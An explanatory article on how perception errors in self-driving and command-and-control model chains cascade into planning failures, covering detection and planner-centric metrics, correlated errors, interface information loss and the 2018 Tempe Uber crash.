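# Cascading failures in connected AI systems: how perception errors reach planners and command-and-control recommenders

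## The parts and how they are connected

Many AI systems that act in the physical world are chains of models. One model turns camera or radar data into descriptions of nearby objects, another forecasts how those objects will move, and a third chooses an action or proposes one to a person. Dividing the work this way lets engineers build, test and replace each model separately. But each model relies on the output of the one before it, so an early mistake can affect every later model. A cascading failure occurs when a fault in one part causes or worsens faults in others. Self-driving cars, rescue services, air defence and military targeting all use such chains.

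### A pedestrian at a crossing

When a pedestrian steps onto a crossing 30 metres ahead of a self-driving car, several connected parts of the car's system determine its response. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) gives their classical order as sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control, with a map and an estimate of the car's own position alongside. Autoware, an open-source self-driving software package, is a good example because it documents the data passed between these parts down to individual message fields.

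The sensors output camera images, radar returns and a point cloud, which is the set of points that a laser scanner (lidar) measures around the car. These raw measurements don't yet identify objects such as pedestrians. The detector, a neural network, processes one frame at a time and outputs a list of objects, each with a position, a shape, a class and a score. According to Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*, the default lidar detector keeps only objects that score at least 0.35. It would therefore omit a pedestrian who scores 0.34, though a second, cruder detector that groups neighbouring laser points runs alongside it.

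The tracker links detections across frames into tracks, each of which is the running record of one object. It gives the pedestrian an ID, estimates her velocity, and sends out its tracks ten times a second. If a detector briefly misses her, the tracker can continue her track using its own estimate. The predictor then adds the paths she may take next. In the default setup, it works these out from the lanes on a stored map.

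The planner, the component that chooses the car's next actions, receives a fixed-form record of each detected object. Autoware's *Perception* lists the fields: an ID, a probability that the object exists, a probability for each class label, a position, velocity and acceleration, a shape, and the predicted paths with a confidence for each. The position and motion come with a covariance, a measure of how far off the estimate may be. According to Autoware's *Planning*, the planner also receives the laser points that do not belong to the ground, a grid that marks blind spots, and the state of the traffic lights. It may therefore detect something on the crossing even if the object list omits it, but the laser points alone include no class or velocity.

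The planner sends the controller a trajectory, a sequence of positions, speeds and accelerations that in this case ends in a stop before the crossing. The controller turns that into a target steering angle, speed and acceleration, which an adapter converts into pedal positions (Autoware's *Control component design* gives the full list). By this stage the data no longer include the pedestrian, only the deceleration planned in response to her.

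Some current cars no longer divide the work this way. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024, replaced the whole stack from camera to steering with a single neural network. Testers of such a network have no handover between detector and planner to inspect. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has kept part of the older structure. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes components that learn jointly and pass dense numerical codes to each other, but also output explicit objects. It also describes a separate layer on the car that checks each trajectory.

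### An unidentified vessel

Command and control means directing forces, vehicles or rescuers from a distance, and its chains work in a similar way. Suppose a small boat with a dead transponder drifts towards a shipping lane. A coastal radar picks up an echo and passes on a position and a time. A patrol aircraft films the same water, and a perception model turns the film into a statement such as "fishing boat, 12 metres". Fusion software checks whether the two reports describe the same boat and, if so, merges them into one track on a shared picture, the live map that everyone in the operations room uses. A command-and-control recommender, software that ranks or proposes options for the person in charge, uses the track to list possible responses: call the boat by radio, send a lifeboat, send a helicopter or keep watching. The duty officer chooses one and a crew carries it out.

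Each step drops information here as well. The officer has a symbol, a label and a ranked list, and probably never looks at the radar echo. If the fusion software has attached the identity of a tug passing nearby to the boat's echo, the recommender receives a report of a tug under way, and ranking "keep watching" first is sensible given that report.

Unlike the car's chain, this one has a person between the recommendation and the action. Its parts may also have different owners. For example, a port might own the radar, an air force the aircraft and a coastguard the software.

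### When the parts have different owners

*Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (Maier, 1998) proposed two criteria for calling such an arrangement a system of systems. The first is operational independence, meaning that the component systems can still do useful work if the whole is taken apart. The second is managerial independence, meaning that the components are acquired separately, actually run independently, and continue to exist outside the whole. Complexity and geographic spread are not criteria. Maier classes an air defence network without a single acquisition or command authority as a system of systems, and an individual missile system as an ordinary system. An air defence network that one body bought and ran would also be an ordinary system if that body had removed the redundancy that lets the components work alone.

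A car's driving stack fails both tests. A tracker has nothing to track without a detector, a trajectory is useless without a car to follow it, and the parts normally serve only the car's purpose.

A robotaxi fleet with remote staff is harder to classify. Each car can carry passengers without the others, so the fleet mostly passes the first test. But one company runs the cars and manages the people who answer their requests for help. Sommerville, in *Refining Maier's classification of systems of systems*, interprets managerial independence as management by separate organisations, and on that reading the fleet alone does not qualify as a system of systems. A larger system that also included the city's traffic lights, the power company and the fire brigade probably would. By the same test, a targeting network would qualify if its sensors and weapons came from several armed services, each with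 its own procurement office and operating units, but not if a single organisation bought and operated it as one machine.

The label matters because it bears on who can change which parts. Maier traces many troubled projects to developers who overestimated their control over the components, and he says the greatest leverage and the greatest dangers are at the interfaces. *A network perspective on assessing system architectures* (Potts, Sartor and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a firm that adds a new sensor to a maritime rescue command system, which itself belongs to a wider set of independently run systems. If the new sensor makes different kinds of mistakes from the old one, earlier tests of the whole chain no longer describe the current chain, and the owners of the other parts may not know it.

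### Kinds of failure

A single part can fail without affecting the rest. In Autoware's design, for example, if a camera fails and its detections stop, the tracker continues with the remaining detectors.

In a cascading failure, a fault in one part spreads to others. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) gives the usual example, in which perception misclassifies a traffic light, the planner plots the wrong path, and a collision may follow. The planner works as designed but receives a well-formed message with false content. Peerenboom, whose scheme for infrastructure IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018) summarises, uses the term "escalating failure" for a disruption that aggravates another that arose independently. The two kinds of failure are hard to separate in a chain of models, since a late detection can create one planning problem and aggravate another in the same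 second, so it is simpler to call both cascading.

A common-cause failure looks like a cascading failure from outside, but the parts fail together from one shared cause, without one causing the next, as when low sun blinds two forward cameras at once. The car-safety standard ISO 26262, in the wording reproduced in Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*, defines common-cause failures as dependent failures that are not cascading. The remedies also differ, because a second camera protects well against a broken camera but not against low sun that blinds both.

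Power engineers use "cascade" more narrowly. Fraunhofer's *Cascading Failure* quotes an international definition in which generators or lines trip one after another because of excessive loading. When one line trips, its current shifts to the neighbouring lines, which overload and trip in turn. Spare capacity can stop this spread of load, but doubling a planner's computing power does not stop it from acting on a false statement passed along a perception chain.

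Network models that simulate failure by removing parts are of limited use for studying AI chains, where a part can also fail by continuing to run and sending out wrong positions. Potts and colleagues represented two real architectures, one for military communications and one for search and rescue, as networks of dependent parts, then removed parts from each. Both networks held up fairly well against random removals and worse against targeted ones. Potts and colleagues conclude that how failure spreads between different kinds of parts needs considerably more study.

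Actual events mix these kinds. In December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that a concentrated spike in requests created a backlog, which delayed some replies and added to the congestion. The power cut was the shared cause, followed by an overload, this time of a request queue, and then by stationary robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. The legal scholar Smith identified this blocking pattern from images of the day in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, and suggests that the jam may be hard to clear if the system treats each car as independent. All of this could happen without a perception model making a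 mistake. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist quoted in Fortune (2025), saw no apparent software failure in the cars and called the event an "operational management failure".

### Scoring one part

Developers commonly score a detector on a static dataset, a fixed set of recorded and labelled examples. Suppose one scene contains ten real pedestrians and the detector, with its cut-off at 0.35, reports eight. Six of these are real and two are ghosts, objects that do not exist. Precision is the share of reports that are real, here 6/8 or 75%. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports, here 6/10 or 60%. Lowering the cut-off to 0.2 adds four reports, two of them real, so recall rises to 80% and precision falls to 8/12, about 67%.

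Average precision spares the tester the choice of a cut-off. Rank all twelve reports from the highest score to the lowest, and say that the ghosts stand at ranks 4, 7, 9 and 11. Go down the list, and at each real pedestrian note the precision so far. Then add up these values and divide by the number of real pedestrians:

(1 + 1 + 1 + 4/5 + 5/6 + 6/8 + 7/10 + 8/12) / 10 = 0.675

The two pedestrians the detector never reports contribute zero. Benchmarks differ in details such as how closely a report must fit a real object to count as a match, and they usually average the result over several object classes.

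The sum is the same whether the two missing pedestrians are at a bus stop 70 metres away or on the crossing.

### A recorded drive and a simulated one

In open-loop evaluation, the stack's output does not affect its next input. For example, a tester might play the stack a recorded drive in which the pedestrian from the earlier example stands still 30 metres ahead and a human driver brakes for her at once. If the detector misses her for the first second, the planner proposes to hold 50 km/h. The next frame still shows the view from a slowing car, because the recording includes the human driver's braking. The tester can count the missed frames or measure how far the proposed trajectory departs from the one the human drove.

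In closed-loop evaluation, the system's actions affect what it encounters next. The plan moves a simulated car, and the simulator has to produce the view from each new position. At 50 km/h, the car travels 14 metres in one second, and braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 16 metres. If the planner brakes as soon as the pedestrian appears on its list, and the brakes respond without delay, the car stops a few centimetres short of her. If the miss lasts a tenth of a second longer, the car hits her at about 14 km/h. In the recording, the two cases differ only in having ten or eleven missed frames, but closed-loop evaluation shows that one is a near miss and the other an injury.

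The two methods can share material. Waymo (2026) shows a simulation of its driving software evading a car on the wrong side of the road. The simulation first follows a real event, then continues with camera and lidar images supplied by a generative model. It needs these images because no recording contains the view from a place where the car never went. Much of the dispute over closed-loop tests is about whether such images are good enough, and the loop can also make small errors grow.

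Scoring each part separately can still miss a failure of the whole system. *MoDitector* (2025), a method for testing self-driving systems module by module, scores the planner by whether its trajectory collides with objects that the upstream modules detected, and the controller by how closely the car's movement matches the plan. This assigns blame fairly because it does not penalise the planner for the detector's mistakes. But when the car misses the pedestrian for 1.1 seconds, the planner avoids every object on its list and the controller follows the plan, so neither shows an error. The detector misses one pedestrian for eleven frames, which would barely change its average score over a large dataset, even though the car hits the pedestrian.

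## Which perception errors change what a planner does

Most perception errors have little effect on driving. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) calculated how hard a car would have to brake or swerve because of each error that detectors and trackers made on two collections of recorded drives (*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*). Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds they chose for a critical error. Whether an error matters depends on its kind, how long it lasts, where the object is and which planner receives it.

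### Kinds of error

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) groups the uncertainties in a car's perception of its surroundings into existence, class and state (values such as position and speed). Timing and identity errors fit these groups less neatly because they often appear only in a comparison of several frames. The table applies each kind of error to the car approaching the crossing at 50 km/h.

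| Error | At the crossing | Likely effect on the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Miss | The detector omits the pedestrian | The car holds its speed |
| Ghost | The detector reports a pedestrian on an empty crossing | The car brakes for nothing, and the car behind may hit it |
| Wrong class | The detector labels her a cyclist | The predictor gives her a cyclist's paths, so the car yields at the wrong place or time |
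| Wrong position | Her reported position is 3 m beyond her real one | The planner sets the stopping point 3 m too far on |
| Wrong speed | She is walking, but her track has a speed of zero | The planner expects her to stay at the kerb |
| Delay | The object list arrives half a second late | The car covers another 7 m before it starts to brake |
| Swapped identity | Two people pass each other and the tracker exchanges their IDs | Each inherits the other's past motion, so the predictor may send the person entering the road back to the pavement |
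| Stale information | The tracker extends her old path after she has turned back | The car waits for someone who has left, or drives towards the place where she now stands |

Whether an error makes a situation look safer or more dangerous matters as much as the kind of error. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which links perception errors to failures of the whole vehicle, groups missed objects with the speed and distance errors that make a dangerous situation look safe. After such an error, the car may not brake when it should. Ghost objects and the opposite speed and distance errors make a safe situation look dangerous, so the car brakes unnecessarily.

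Ghosts and misses have different consequences, so Kaul and colleagues measure them separately. For a ghost, they calculate the braking needed to avoid it in each frame. If a motionless ghost appears 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 8 metres per second, and the system takes 0.3 seconds to react, the car must brake at 8² / (2 × (25 − 8 × 0.3)), or about 1.4 metres per second squared. They then multiply the average braking by the ghost's duration to get the total speed loss. One ghost lasted 19 seconds and never required more than gentle braking, but the speed loss came to 26 km/h. For a miss, they use the highest braking needed at any moment. In their example, a detector failed for about 16 seconds to report a real vehicle in the car's own lane, and the braking needed peaked at 2.4 metres per second squared. Both measures are calculated from recordings, and Kaul and colleagues say they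 do not replace closed-loop tests.

Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues (2025), in *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World*, ran a planner in closed loop. They gave it the true objects from nuPlan, a planning benchmark built on recorded drives, and added one kind of error at a time. With true objects, the planner had a driving score of 0.928, where 1 is perfect. When they moved objects within 20 metres of the car 0.6 metres farther away, the score fell to 0.858. When they moved the same objects 0.6 metres closer, it rose slightly, to 0.935, because the car kept a larger distance. Average precision was almost the same in both cases, at 83.3 and 83.2. Rotating objects by 7.5 degrees lowered the driving score to 0.854, and a delay of half a second lowered it to 0.898, while average precision stayed at a perfect 100 in both tests.

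One perception error can also cause another. *ADPerf* (2025) traced a frozen car to slow processing. The delay made the system drop frames, and the tracker discarded objects that had gone undetected for over a second. When these objects were detected again, they had no motion history, so their predicted paths were poor, and the planner kept replanning until the car stopped moving. Losing an object's history can have worse results at speed. In the highway runs of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the car ahead vanished from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, and the controller treated it as a new object when it reappeared. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision.

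### Planning-critical and planning-invariant errors

Distance is only a rough guide to which perception errors matter. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out how to argue that a perception component is safe, notes that missing an object may be hazardous if it is close to the car but harmless if it is far away. However, missing a parked car two metres to the side may matter less than missing a stopped one 40 metres ahead.

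*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) uses the planner to define which perception errors matter. It assumes a planner that maximises expected utility. The function U(s, a) gives the value of taking action a when the world is in state s. Because s is uncertain, the planner averages U over the possible states, weighted by the probability perception assigns to each, and picks the action with the highest average.

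In their example, a car 2 metres wide is on a road 6 metres wide, with a traffic cone somewhere on a line across the road. The car can drive on, which has a utility of −10 if it hits the cone and 0 otherwise, or brake hard, which has a utility of −5 wherever the cone is. The cone is actually between 2 and 3 metres left of the car's centre line, so driving on has a utility of 0, 5 more than braking. But perception places the cone between 0 and 1 metre to the left, in the car's path. If the cone were there, driving on would have a utility of −10, 5 less than braking, so the car makes an emergency stop for a cone it would have passed.

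The size of that change depends on how two things line up: the perception error and the difference in utility between the two actions. Write p for the true probabilities of the cone's positions, q for the perceived ones, a* for the action that is best given the truth, and a for an alternative. The advantage of a* over a then changes by

sum over all s of (q(s) − p(s)) × (U(s, a*) − U(s, a))

For continuous positions, the sum becomes an integral. In the cone example, the sum is −10, which changes the advantage of driving on from 5 to −5. Li and Yang treat the two brackets as vectors and split the error into a planning-critical part, which lies along the utility difference, and a planning-invariant part, which is perpendicular to it and adds nothing to the sum. The planning-critical part is only a third of the error in the example, by squared length, but it reverses the decision.

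A larger error can be harmless. If perception put the cone between 2 and 3 metres to the right, it would be wrong by 5 metres instead of 2, but the car's path would still be clear, the sum would be zero, and the whole error would be planning-invariant.

A planning-critical error usually means one that changes the planner's decision. Li and Yang define the term somewhat more broadly. Under their definition, an error that cuts the advantage of driving on from 5 to 1 also has a planning-critical part, even though the car still drives on. Some errors increase the advantage of the right action. To score a set of detections, Li and Yang compare a* with every alternative the planner considers and take the largest loss of advantage.

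The effect of a perception error depends on the car as well as the scene. Li and Yang removed a stationary obstacle from the input of a car moving at 14 metres per second. When the car limited its braking for comfort, it needed about 30 metres to stop, and missing the obstacle was worst at 30 metres. At 20 or 25 metres, the car would have hit the obstacle even with correct detection. A measure that took impact speed into account would probably score missed detections at those distances as serious too, since late braking still softens a collision. Li and Yang warn that scores of this kind are comparable only when they come from the same planner.

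### Errors that last

Detectors often repeat a mistake from one frame to the next. A pedestrian in a dark coat against a dark wall looks much the same a tenth of a second later, so a detector that has just missed her is likely to miss her again.

Suppose that a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability that it misses ten frames in a row, starting from a given frame, is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If each miss instead has a probability of 0.9 of leading to another, the probability is 0.01 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.4%, even though the per-frame accuracy is still 99%.

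At ten frames per second, ten consecutive misses last one second, which was almost all the margin the car at the crossing had. With one pedestrian always in view, the detector with independent misses would miss ten or more frames in a row about once in 300 billion years, while the detector with correlated misses would do so roughly every four minutes.

A tracker that keeps tracking an object through short gaps in detection removes most of the danger from isolated misses, but much less of the danger from long runs of misses. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stopped vehicle and assumes that the tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive misses and that five more lead to a crash. With the probabilities above, the chance of fourteen misses in a row is 10⁻²⁸ if misses are independent and about 0.25% if they tend to persist.

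Simulations support the same conclusion. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) varied how much of the time a car detected the vehicle ahead and how long the gaps in detection lasted. Collisions fell as detection rose to about 75% of the time, but further increases made no difference. The length of the gaps had a much larger effect. A safety argument therefore needs to cover sequences of errors, and *The missing link* bases its argument on patterns of misperception instead of single frames.

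### Scoring a detector by its effect on the plan

Planner-centric metrics weight each error by how much it changes a plan. The tester runs a planner twice on the same scene, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measures the difference between the two plans.

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, did this with a neural network that they trained on 1.2 million vehicle trajectories from nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. The network takes a map and the objects from the past two seconds. It divides the area around the car into squares 30 centimetres wide and gives the probability that the car will be in each square at successive moments over about the next four seconds. Philion and colleagues then compare the two sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,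 a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

D = sum over all squares x of P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

Here P is computed from the true objects and Q from the detected ones. The sum of D over the future moments is the planning KL-divergence (PKL), which is zero for a perfect detector.

Suppose that, given the true objects, the network assigns a 90% probability to driving on and 10% to stopping. A ghost in the lane changes these to 20% and 80%, so D is about 1.15 (with natural logarithms). A ghost parked at the roadside changes them to 88% and 12%, so D is about 0.002. Average precision would count one ghost in each case.

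The same thing happened with real detections. Philion and colleagues ranked a leading detector's outputs by PKL. In the worst scene, a false detection directly ahead made a truck appear to move backwards. In the best scene, the detector reported several nonexistent pedestrians, but they did not change the car's plan because it was waiting at a traffic light.

To check whether the ranking made sense, Philion and colleagues asked online workers which of two sets of detections was more dangerous in 75 scenes where PKL disagreed with the nuScenes Detection Score. That score is a common benchmark that combines average precision with errors in position, size, heading and speed. The workers sided with PKL in 79% of 730 responses. This is fairly weak evidence about safety, because the workers judged short animations and Philion and colleagues doubted that all of them understood the task. PKL also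 assumes that other road users do not react to the car during the few seconds the metric covers.

Li and Yang object that a change of plan is a poor measure of harm. A wide detour around a ghost cone is a large change of plan that does little harm. The harm is much greater when perception misplaces a real cone and the car swerves only slightly, then hits it. Li and Yang's own score can distinguish these cases because it compares utilities. When ten drivers judged pairs of scenes on which this score and PKL disagreed, they agreed with Li and Yang's score 61% of the time. When a detector was trained for fifteen rounds, neither metric improved much after the seventh, although the nuScenes score tended to keep rising.

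Researchers can also use a planner to find where an error would matter before one occurs. Philion and colleagues inserted ghosts at each point of a grid and found that the most harmful ones were usually on the car's most likely path. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) uses a similar idea while the car is driving. Its method gives the planner hypothetical objects and runs the detector in the places where an object would change the plan. On 155 simulated routes that required braking, this method missed fewer necessary braking episodes than the other perception methods tested, and the difference was significant against two of them. The test covered only braking, while a separate program steered, and the paper does not claim that the test measures driving safety.

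### Which scores predict driving

By 2023 there were several rival scores, but little evidence that any predicted driving performance better than average precision. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested this in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They trained eight lidar detectors of different designs and saved each after 36 and 72 hours of training, which gave 16 detectors. They ran each on the same 36 routes, which were about 1.5 kilometres long and had dense traffic. The tracker, planner and controller stayed the same throughout, and the simulator gave the car its lane and the state of the traffic lights directly.

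Schreier and colleagues then calculated how closely each detection score correlated with the number of collisions and with CARLA's driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, report a similar comparison from their own earlier simulations, using collision rate. They also include their own score, NDS-USC, which extends the nuScenes score by testing whether the reported box covers the real object as seen from the car and is no farther away than the object. The table shows the absolute values of the correlations, from 0 for no linear relationship to 1 for a perfect linear relationship.

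| Detection score | Driving score (Schreier and colleagues) | Collisions (Schreier and colleagues) | Collision rate (Liao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.852 | 0.907 | 0.806 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 | 0.699 |
| Average precision weighted by heading | 0.742 | 0.894 | – |
| Average distance between the two plans | 0.784 | 0.770 | – |
| Distance between the two plans' end points | 0.703 | 0.653 | – |
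| NDS-USC | – | – | 0.925 |

All the scores in Schreier and colleagues' test predicted driving performance fairly well, and they took a few minutes of computing per detector, compared with three days for driving. The planner-centric measures did worse than plain average precision, especially at predicting collisions, and Schreier and colleagues warn against relying on them alone. Li and Yang's objection may explain part of this, since the distance between two plans doesn't measure how much worse the new plan is. The test included neither PKL nor Li and Yang's score, so the warning applies most directly to simple distances between plans.

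The differences near the top of the table are small for a sample of 16. A standard 95% interval around the 0.852 for the nuScenes score runs from about 0.62 to 0.95, which includes every other value in that column. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the 16 detectors form eight pairs. Giving more weight to nearby objects raised the correlation of average precision with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the driving score. Schreier and colleagues suggest that this weighting favours cautious cars that complete less of the route. For scores of planned trajectories, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found a strong correlation with closed-loop driving but also some reversed rankings.

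### What has changed since 2023

Later work also finds that detection scores help predict driving performance, but it changes what counts as a good detection. Liao and colleagues also found the nuScenes score more predictive than average precision. Their higher figure for NDS-USC suggests that much of the remaining gap comes from errors on the side of an object that faces the car. Across nine detectors, improvements in the standard scores did not always improve the safety-oriented one. When they trained a combined perception and planning model to give more weight to the near side of objects, its collision rate fell by nearly 30%.

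Tanaka and colleagues' planning-aware average precision is based on the same reasoning. It leaves out hidden objects, which rarely affect the plan, and compares the corners of the detected and real boxes instead of their centres. A detection counts as a miss if it places the object's nearest surface more than half a metre too far away. A companion score, latency-aware average precision, compares each detection with the object's position when the detector finishes computing.

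These changes reorder the detectors. BEVFusion, which combines cameras and lidar, had the highest standard average precision of the six detectors tested, at 68.4, against 56.3 for the lidar detector CenterPoint. On the planning-aware score, CenterPoint beat BEVFusion 36.9 to 26.0. Tanaka and colleagues did not drive with these detectors, so the new order is untested on the road or in simulation. Their experiment with artificial errors also suggests that the score penalises errors in distant objects too heavily. When objects more than 20 metres away were shifted 0.6 metres farther away, the planning-aware score fell from 100 to 25, but the driving score fell only from 0.928 to 0.925.

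Schreier and colleagues noted that using a single planner limited their results. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) tested two planners in 16-second closed-loop drives on recorded scenes, where other road users kept to their recorded paths. When given the true objects, one planner completed 89.7% of the drives without a failure such as a collision or a stall, and the other completed 56.8%. Better detection could not be expected to fix most of the second planner's failures, because they occurred even with perfect information. Adapting published detectors to a new vehicle improved their detections, and driving then improved in five of the six combinations of detector and planner. Better detection therefore usually helps, but how much it can help depends on the planner.

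### High scores and broken driving rules

A correlation across detectors describes their average behaviour, but a particular set of small errors can still cause a crash, as Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) showed in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*. They tested two planners in five simulated situations, including overtaking a stationary vehicle and turning left across oncoming traffic. They had first tuned the system until 100 random samples of typical errors, drawn from a statistical model of the BEVFusion detector, caused no collisions in any situation.

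Sadeghi and colleagues still found sequences of errors that made the planners break driving rules in all five situations. Most of these sequences scored above the 99th percentile of BEVFusion's own results on recorded drives. In one left turn, a single missed detection out of about 390 and position errors averaging 6 centimetres were enough to make the planner break a rule. The scores stayed high because the errors were few and small and came mainly when the car was close to another vehicle, while perception of vehicles not involved in the collision was almost perfect. The researchers also tried a score with an added penalty for long unbroken misses. Most of the failures they found with it scored higher than BEVFusion did on any of its validation recordings.

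It is unknown how often such sequences would occur in traffic. Each sequence was fairly likely under the statistical model, but random sampling had not produced any of them. Random changes to the errors also soon stopped the sequences from causing a failure. Sadeghi and colleagues could not show whether the total probability of all such sequences is above or below a given safety limit.

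## How an error passes from one module to the next, and what can stop it

### What an interface leaves out

A planner works from a summary of the scene, which may leave out how uncertain that summary is. Suppose a car's detector finds a pale shape on the road and judges it 55% likely to be a plastic bag and 45% likely to be a child. If the interface passes on only the most likely label, the planner receives "plastic bag", just as it would if the detector were 99.9% sure, and the car drives on. If the planner received both probabilities, even a crude calculation would favour braking. If hitting a child is 10,000 times as bad as braking for a bag, the car should brake whenever the probability of a child is above about 1 in 10,000.

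Plain labels also discard weak evidence that would be strong in combination. Suppose 5% of the objects at a certain spot are pedestrians, and a camera and a radar each give a 40% probability that a new object is a pedestrian. The prior odds are 5 to 95, or 0.0526. Each sensor alone raises them to 40 to 60, a factor of 12.67. If the two sensors err independently, the combined odds are 0.0526 × 12.67 × 12.67, or about 8.4, which is a probability of 89%. But if each sensor sends only its most likely label, the fusion software receives two labels of "not a pedestrian".

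Sculley, Holt and other Google engineers observed in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that developers too often pass rich information between models as plain numbers. They list this habit among the warning signs of a badly built system. A score of 0.55 on its own could be a calibrated probability, meaning that 55% of the objects with that score are what the label says, or it could be useful only for ranking objects.

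Sending the score doesn't guarantee that later modules will use it well. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) examines a system that captioned photographs in three steps. A detector listed words for what was in the picture, each with a score. A language model, which had no access to the picture, turned the words into 500 likely sentences, and a reranker chose the sentence that best matched the picture. One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't there. The detector had given "blender" a score of only 0.57, but the language model built an odd sentence around the word and the reranker chose it. All three components contributed to the error, and Nushi and colleagues could not divide the blame among them.

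### Why accuracies do not simply multiply

The accuracy of a chain of modules equals the product of the modules' accuracies only if the modules fail independently and every failure ruins the final result. Under those conditions, a chain of four modules that are each 99% accurate works 0.99⁴, or about 96%, of the time.

The same conditions often cause several modules to fail. If all four fail in the same 1% of cases, perhaps in fog, the chain works 99% of the time, compared with 96% if their failures never coincide. Correlated errors therefore make a chain of necessary modules more reliable than you would calculate by multiplying their success rates, but they make modules that back each other up less reliable. Two detectors that each miss 1% of pedestrians would both miss the same pedestrian in 0.01% of cases if their errors were independent, but in 1% of cases if they always failed together.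 A safety argument that multiplied the two miss rates would then understate the risk by a factor of 100.

Modules can also absorb errors. Let E mean that the detector makes an error and F that the planner produces a bad plan. Then

P(F) = P(E) × P(F | E) + P(not E) × P(F | not E)

Suppose the detector errs in 1% of cases, and the planner fails in 1% of cases even with correct input. Multiplying the accuracies assumes that every detector error leads to a bad plan, and gives a failure rate of about 2%. If the planner still produces a good plan after 80% of detector errors, the rate is 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 1.2%. Kaul and colleagues found that most perception errors require no hard braking, which suggests that planners often produce good plans despite such errors.

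The product can also be too optimistic. Developers often measure a planner's accuracy with perfect input, but a detection can count as correct and still be half a metre out. If such small errors sometimes lead to a bad plan, the planner's failure rate in the real chain will be higher than the 1% measured in isolation.

Engineers also tune each module to the ones before it, so correcting one module can make the whole system perform worse. Suppose a detector reports every object one metre closer than it is. The car stops too early, so the engineers reduce the planner's stopping distance from three metres to two, which makes the car stop three metres from real objects. If another team later corrects the detector without changing the planner, the car will stop only two metres away, even though the detector's score has improved.

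A model trained on another model's output can adapt to that model's errors without anyone noticing. Sculley and colleagues warn that a model trained on badly calibrated input has probably fitted itself to the bad calibration, so an unannounced correction to that input can make its predictions worse. They also describe "correction cascades", in which developers train one model to correct another, then a third to correct the second. Eventually, improving any single model makes the whole system worse.

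Nushi and colleagues observed a case like this, in which the detector wrongly listed "computer" for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. Correcting the list made the caption worse, because the language model had learned that teddy bears rarely wear glasses and so wrote about a person.

To find out which component mattered most, Nushi and colleagues paid online workers to simulate improved components. The workers corrected the detector's word lists, removed clumsy or implausible sentences from the language model's output, or picked the best of the reranker's top ten captions. The system then ran again with each correction, and other workers rated the new captions. Only 57.8% of the original captions for 1,000 pictures were satisfactory. Correcting the detector brought an 18% improvement, correcting the language model 3%, and correcting the reranker 27%. The system's designers had expected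 the detector to matter more than the reranker.

These percentages apply to one old captioning system, but the method also works for cars. *Beyond the Benchmark* used much the same method when it gave two planners the true objects.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 72 km/h with one operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the car's data. The table follows the timeline in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

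| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None, not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the neighbouring lane | None |
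| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Can no longer steer around her; holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator turns the wheel at 63 km/h |

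The sensors detected the woman when she was about 107 metres away, which left plenty of room to stop. The error became dangerous in the step from classification to prediction. Uber's software predicted an object's path from its track history and from a goal, such as following the lane, that depended on its class. Whenever the class changed, the software ignored the earlier history. It then treated the woman as a new object with no known velocity, and usually assumed she was stationary. The software did not count a stationary object in the next lane as an obstacle, so the car kept going.

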